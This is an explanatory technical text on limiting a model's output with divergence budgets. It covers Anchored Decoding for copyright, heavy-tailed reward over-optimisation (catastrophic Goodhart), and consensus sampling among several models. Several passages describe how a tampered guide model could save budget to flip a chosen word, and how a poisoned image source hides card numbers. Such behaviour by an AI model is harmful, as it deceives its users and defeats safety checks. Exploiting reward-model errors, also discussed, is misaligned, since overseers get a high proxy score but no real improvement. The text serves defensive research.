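These are the percentages of words that an 8-billion-parameter system got wrong. At 0 decibels the speech is as loud as the noise, and lower values mean more noise:

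| Recording | No contrast | Fixed w = 0.1 | Fixed w = 0.4 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| 0 dB | 3.67 | 3.32 | 4.10 | 3.30 |
| −5 dB | 9.45 | 8.89 | 10.11 | 8.66 |
| −10 dB | 23.58 | 21.87 | 20.30 | 21.67 |
| −15 dB | 37.23 | 33.85 | 31.50 | 33.69 |

The adaptive rule always did better than using no contrast. In light noise, it matched or beat the best fixed weight without requiring anyone to know the noise level, but in heavy noise it did worse than a fixed weight of 0.4. Using the bell-shaped factor alone reduced errors on clean recordings from 1.01% at a fixed weight of 0.3 to 0.82%, but slightly increased them in the heaviest noise, from 31.8% to 32.2%. Extreme disagreement was most common in the heaviest noise, so the results do not show that reducing the weight helps when disagreement is extreme.

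Kim and colleagues knew in advance that the noise was in the sound, but a question-answering system doesn't know in advance whether the error is in the document or the model. A bell-shaped weight would avoid amplifying a document that flatly contradicts the model, whether the document is a forgery or a correction of something out of date. Even at a weight of zero, the model would still read the document in the ordinary way, and in Jiang and colleagues' tests ordinary reading gave the right answer for only 1% to 5% of wrong documents.

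## Limiting guidance with a divergence budget

The same weight may hardly change one prediction but completely overturn another. The user can instead set a budget for how far the output may move from that of a trusted model, measured in nats of KL divergence. At each token, the program then gives the guide as much weight as the budget allows.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to copyright. Large language models memorise passages from copyrighted books and sometimes repeat them word for word. Training a model only on public-domain and openly licensed text excludes those books, but the resulting model tends to write less well and supply fewer facts. Anchored Decoding uses this trusted model as the base model and the more capable, riskier model as the guide.

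### From a budget to a weight

Before each token, the method looks for the distribution g that is as close as possible to the guide's prediction without exceeding the budget:

minimise the KL divergence of g from the guide's prediction

subject to: KL divergence of g from the trusted model's prediction ≤ budget

Write p for the trusted model's probability of a token and q for the guide's. The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price λ to each nat of distance from the trusted model. At the best g, the quantity log(g/q) + λ × log(g/p) is the same for every token. Solving for g gives

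g is proportional to p^(λ/(1 + λ)) × q^(1/(1 + λ))

This is the geometric mixture again, with w = 1/(1 + λ). The program finds w as follows:

1. If the budget is zero, w is 0 and the trusted model chooses the token alone.
2. If the guide's own prediction is within the budget, w is 1.
3. Otherwise, the program searches for the one weight that uses up the budget exactly. The divergence always rises with w, so it can use Newton's method, which estimates the answer from the slope of the curve. If an estimate falls outside the range still under consideration, the program tries the midpoint instead.

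In the tablet example, the trusted model gives "whisky" a 5% chance and the hostile guide gives it 98%. A budget of 0.1 nats leads to a weight of 0.20 and a 17% chance of "whisky". Raising the budget to 0.5 nats leads to a weight of 0.36 and a 38% chance. The guide's prediction is 2.84 nats from the trusted model's, so any budget above that lets the guide fully determine the prediction.

A budget prevents the guide from nearly ruling out the other words, which a fixed weight allows. At a fixed weight of 0.1, a guide that gave "water" and "milk" one chance in 10^30 each raised "whisky" to 98.5%. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the search cuts that guide's weight to about 0.02, and "whisky" stays at 17%, the highest probability any guide can give it at this budget.

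### Saving budget for later tokens

A constant limit per token would be wasteful, because the two models agree at many tokens and disagree strongly at a few. Anchored Decoding therefore carries unspent budget forward. If k is the allowance per token, the budget for token number t is

k × t − divergence spent so far − deduction for the prompt

or zero if this is negative. With k = 0.5, no deduction and 0.1 nats spent on each of the first three tokens, the fourth token has a budget of 2 − 0.3, or 1.7 nats.

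The deduction further limits the guide's influence after prompts that the guide seems to have memorised, such as the opening of a famous novel. For each token of the prompt, the program computes the logarithm of the ratio of the guide's probability to the trusted model's. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts that average from the budget. If the average is 4 nats and k is 0.5, the trusted model writes the first eight tokens alone. This is useful because copying tends to start early in the continuation.

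In tests by He and colleagues, carrying budget forward gave a better trade-off between copying and quality than a constant limit or a single lump sum. Removing the deduction made the trade-off slightly worse.

Saved budget is more dangerous when the guide is hostile. Suppose k is 0.5 and the guide agrees exactly with the trusted model for five tokens. The sixth token has a budget of 3 nats, which is enough for the guide to take full control and give "whisky" its 98%. A tampered guide could match the trusted model until it reaches the word an attacker wants to change. The copyright experiments do not test this, because a model that has memorised a book has not been designed to defeat the budget.

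### Why the token budgets add up

The KL divergence between two models over a whole response is the expected sum of their divergences at each token, because the log ratio of their probabilities for a text is a sum over its tokens.

The saving rule keeps the total divergence used after t tokens at or below k × t, whatever text the program has written so far. The divergence of a response of up to T tokens therefore cannot exceed k × T. For 200 tokens at 0.5 nats each, the limit is 100 nats. This limit holds for any guide, but only if the program samples from the combined distribution. Always taking the most probable token would break the limit.

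This satisfies a version of near access-freeness, a criterion that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) introduced in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. The criterion requires a model's output to stay within a fixed divergence of the output of a model trained without access to the protected work.

### What 100 nats permits

Suppose the trusted model would produce some unwanted text with probability e^−150, which is about 10^−65. Let x be the probability of that text under guidance. Sorting all possible texts into "unwanted" and "everything else" cannot increase the KL divergence, so a limit of 100 nats requires

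150 × x − (entropy of a choice with probabilities x and 1 − x) ≤ 100

The entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so x can be as high as about 0.67. The limit applies to the average over responses, and a distribution that diverges by 150 nats in two thirds of responses and by zero in the rest has an average of 100. An event that almost never happens under the trusted model can therefore happen in most responses without violating the guarantee.

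Anchored Decoding is stricter than this for long passages, because its saving rule limits the divergence along every text, not only on average. Suppose the trusted model gives each token of an unwanted 200-token passage a probability of e^−0.75, again e^−150 in total. Using 0.5 nats on each token can raise its probability from 47% to about 93%. The full passage then has about a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, and dividing the budget unevenly does not raise that chance. The figure of 0.67 is realistic only when the improbability is concentrated in one or two tokens.

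The budget also resets with each prompt, so a limit of 100 nats per response does not limit what someone can extract over 50 responses. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still let users recover protected text word for word. A user can send many prompts that each extract a little, or a single prompt that describes the work's ideas without quoting it. The proofs use specially constructed models, and Cohen accepts that the criterion may still be useful in many natural settings.

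### Limiting the largest probability ratio

The stricter variant of Anchored Decoding replaces the average with a maximum. No token's probability may exceed e^budget times its probability under the trusted model. The solution is

guided probability = the smaller of c × q and e^budget × p

where the program chooses c so that the probabilities sum to one. In the tablet example, a budget of 0.5 caps "whisky" at 1.65 × 5%, or about 8%, compared with 38% under the KL limit. "Water" and "milk" get 46% each, because the hostile guide rates them equally.

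The ratios multiply over a text, so with a total budget of 100 the probability of any set of texts can grow by a factor of at most e^100. The event with probability e^−150 can then reach a probability of at most e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22, instead of 0.67. But an event that starts at e^−90 can still become certain under the stricter limit.

In the experiments, the stricter version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. He and colleagues prefer the KL version because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for copyright, where courts look at overall similarity. The stricter version is better when a single word can do harm.

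### Results for six pairs of models

He et al. paired each of three risky models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with each of two trusted ones. One trusted model was Comma 7B, an existing model trained on openly licensed text. The other was TinyComma 1.8B, which they trained to share Llama 3.1's vocabulary. The models in the five pairs other than TinyComma and Llama 3.1 have different vocabularies, so the program combined their predictions byte by byte.

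The models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, and six measures compared the continuations with the originals. The copying gap is the difference between the risky model's score and the trusted model's. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5, and a separate test checked the claims in generated biographies against web searches. These are the results for TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B, with the gap averaged over the six measures:

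| Budget per token | Total for 200 tokens | Copying gap closed | Fluency | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 0 | 100% | 3.02 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99% | 3.52 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 300 | over 99% | 3.86 | 48% |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 4.01 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 4.02 | 53% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 4.02 | 54% |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3% | 4.05 | 54% |
| Risky model alone | no limit | 0% | 4.04 | 52% |

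The paper's headline claim is that the method closes up to 75% of the gap, but the table shows that it can close nearly all of it. The 75% figure is the paper's threshold for "high protection". Among settings that met this threshold, the best fluency scores for the six model pairs ranged from 4.02 to 4.46, compared with 4.04 to 4.53 for the risky models alone. Factual accuracy was about as high as the risky models' or slightly higher. The detailed results for the two Llama 4 pairs are identical even though their trusted models differ, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

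A budget of 1.5 nats also preserved most of the risky model's ability on other tasks. On the HumanEval programming test, the combination solved 48.8% of problems, compared with 50.6% for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% for TinyComma.

For this pair, generating text was only about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone, because the trusted model is much smaller. Working byte by byte was about 1.5 times slower, and computing the deduction for the prompt increased the time to the first byte from 0.19 to 3.6 seconds.

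The proof explains little of the protection at the higher budgets. If the trusted model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of e^−3, the passage has a probability of e^−600, and a total budget of 600 nats lets the guide reproduce it with certainty. Yet the method closed 94% of the gap at that setting and 80% at 1,000 nats. Memorised passages probably contain names and unusual phrases that use far more of the budget than the average token, and a single forced deviation can break the recitation. The protection at these budgets is an experimental result, and it might not hold for a different pair of models or against a more determined user.

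### Distance is not harm

The guarantee depends on how good the trusted model is. Quotations from protected books can enter openly licensed data through blogs and forums, and Anchored Decoding would then treat them as safe. The guarantee also does not cover protected text that a user pastes into the prompt.

He et al. suggest using the same method for privacy, policy compliance and code safety. The trusted model would then need to be reliable in those areas, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a small model trained on licensed text. If the trusted model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 10%, a divergence budget of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, is enough for a guide to make that answer certain.

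A budget can also block useful changes, because a correct fact that the trusted model hasn't learned uses as much of the budget as a copied phrase it hasn't learned. TinyComma described a male American member of the Black Eyed Peas when prompted for a biography of the South Korean singer IU. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, the combination's output still gave IU's birthplace as Los Angeles. At 1.0, it correctly described her as a South Korean singer. Across the biographies, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as the budget grew and more slowly for obscure ones.

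The divergence between the models gives some indication of copying. It was higher after excerpts from copyrighted novels than after new stories from Reddit or requests for biographies. A stronger trusted model would improve the signal, because fewer of the disagreements would come from gaps in its knowledge.

### Rewards with heavy tails

A KL limit on reward guidance is meant to keep an imperfect reward from doing harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the limit can fail when the reward has a heavy upper tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so enormous values, though rare, are still likely enough that the limit can fail.

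For example, suppose the reward of the base model's answers exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and answers with rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion. If a guided model produces those answers 1% of the time, the average reward rises to about 16.5, with a divergence of only 0.15 nats from the base model. Producing answers with rewards above 100,000 once in 10,000 attempts gives the same average with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. Raising the threshold further, and lowering the frequency to keep the average the same, brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

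This trick does not work when the tail is light. If the chance of exceeding t is e^−t, raising the average by 10 this way takes about 10 nats of divergence at either threshold.

If the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the answers that receive them may be no better than the base model's other answers. The guided model then has a very high proxy reward but no more true reward than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof shows that such a model exists within the budget, but it doesn't show that training or guidance will find it. A tiny KL divergence also leaves nearly all answers unchanged, so the immediate loss is that the user doesn't get the improvement they wanted. The rare high-reward answers matter more if they are dangerous.

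Weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit. Real reward models seem to meet only some of these conditions. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using random token sequences and text from a Llama model. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards, but generating the highest-reward one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

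The over-optimization seen in experiments therefore probably has another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are not independent, so that answers with large errors in their favour tend to be worse. A KL budget gives no general protection against this problem either. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can distort the goal when extreme values are real, as with profits from trading shares.

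Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirm the failure and propose limiting a Rényi divergence instead. For an order α above 1, it is

log(sum over all answers of g^α × p^(1 − α)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio. The two versions of Anchored Decoding therefore correspond to the two ends of this range. At order 2, the trick in the example produces a divergence of 11.5 nats with the threshold of 1,000 and 16.1 nats with the threshold of 100,000, so aiming for rarer answers no longer reduces the divergence.

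Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average reward when the reward has a heavy tail that shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale, for some θ between 0 and 1. In their experiments, which included attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher Rényi orders also kept the proxy reward closer to a more reliable one than KL did. The theorem limits how much a bad reward can be inflated, but it does not show that the true reward improves.

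### Requiring agreement among several models

Anchored Decoding needs one model that the user can identify as trustworthy. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that some number s of the available models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their method works on complete answers:

1. The program picks a model at random and has it write an answer.
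2. Every model computes its probability of writing that answer.
3. The program accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again, and after R rejections it declines to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe and would write a certain harmful answer once in 10^12 attempts, while a tampered model writes it half the time. The program draws the harmful answer in about one round in six, but accepts it only about 6 times in 10^12. The chance that a round both draws and accepts the answer is therefore one in 10^12, the same as the chance that a safe model writes it.

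The chance of drawing and accepting an answer in one round equals the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average over the s safe models. With R rounds, the risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. For R = 10, the largest probability ratio for the whole answer is at most 10, or ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. This limit holds for every possible set of unwanted answers, so the user doesn't have to define harm.

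The drawback is that the program may decline to answer. If the two safe models share at least 20% of their probability, it declines at most 0.9^R of the time, or 35% for R = 10 and 1.5% for R = 40. But two good language models may share almost none of their probability over long answers, because they word things differently. Kalai and colleagues consider this a crucial limitation and expect the method to work better for short or tightly specified answers. The method also can't guarantee answers unless a majority of the models are safe, and it fails if the same prompt misleads most of them.

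One test of consensus sampling used three image sources, one of which had been tampered with to hide a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it never declined to return an image. The test was favourable because the two safe sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of tampered images could be as high as 12%.

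*Reliable Consensus Sampling*, from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), reduces refusals by keeping the rejected answers. When no answer passes, one version has an even chance of declining or returning a rejected answer. The original limit on risk then no longer holds. With one round and one tampered model out of three, the program draws the tampered model's answer a third of the time, almost always rejects it, and then returns it in half of those cases, or about one time in six overall.
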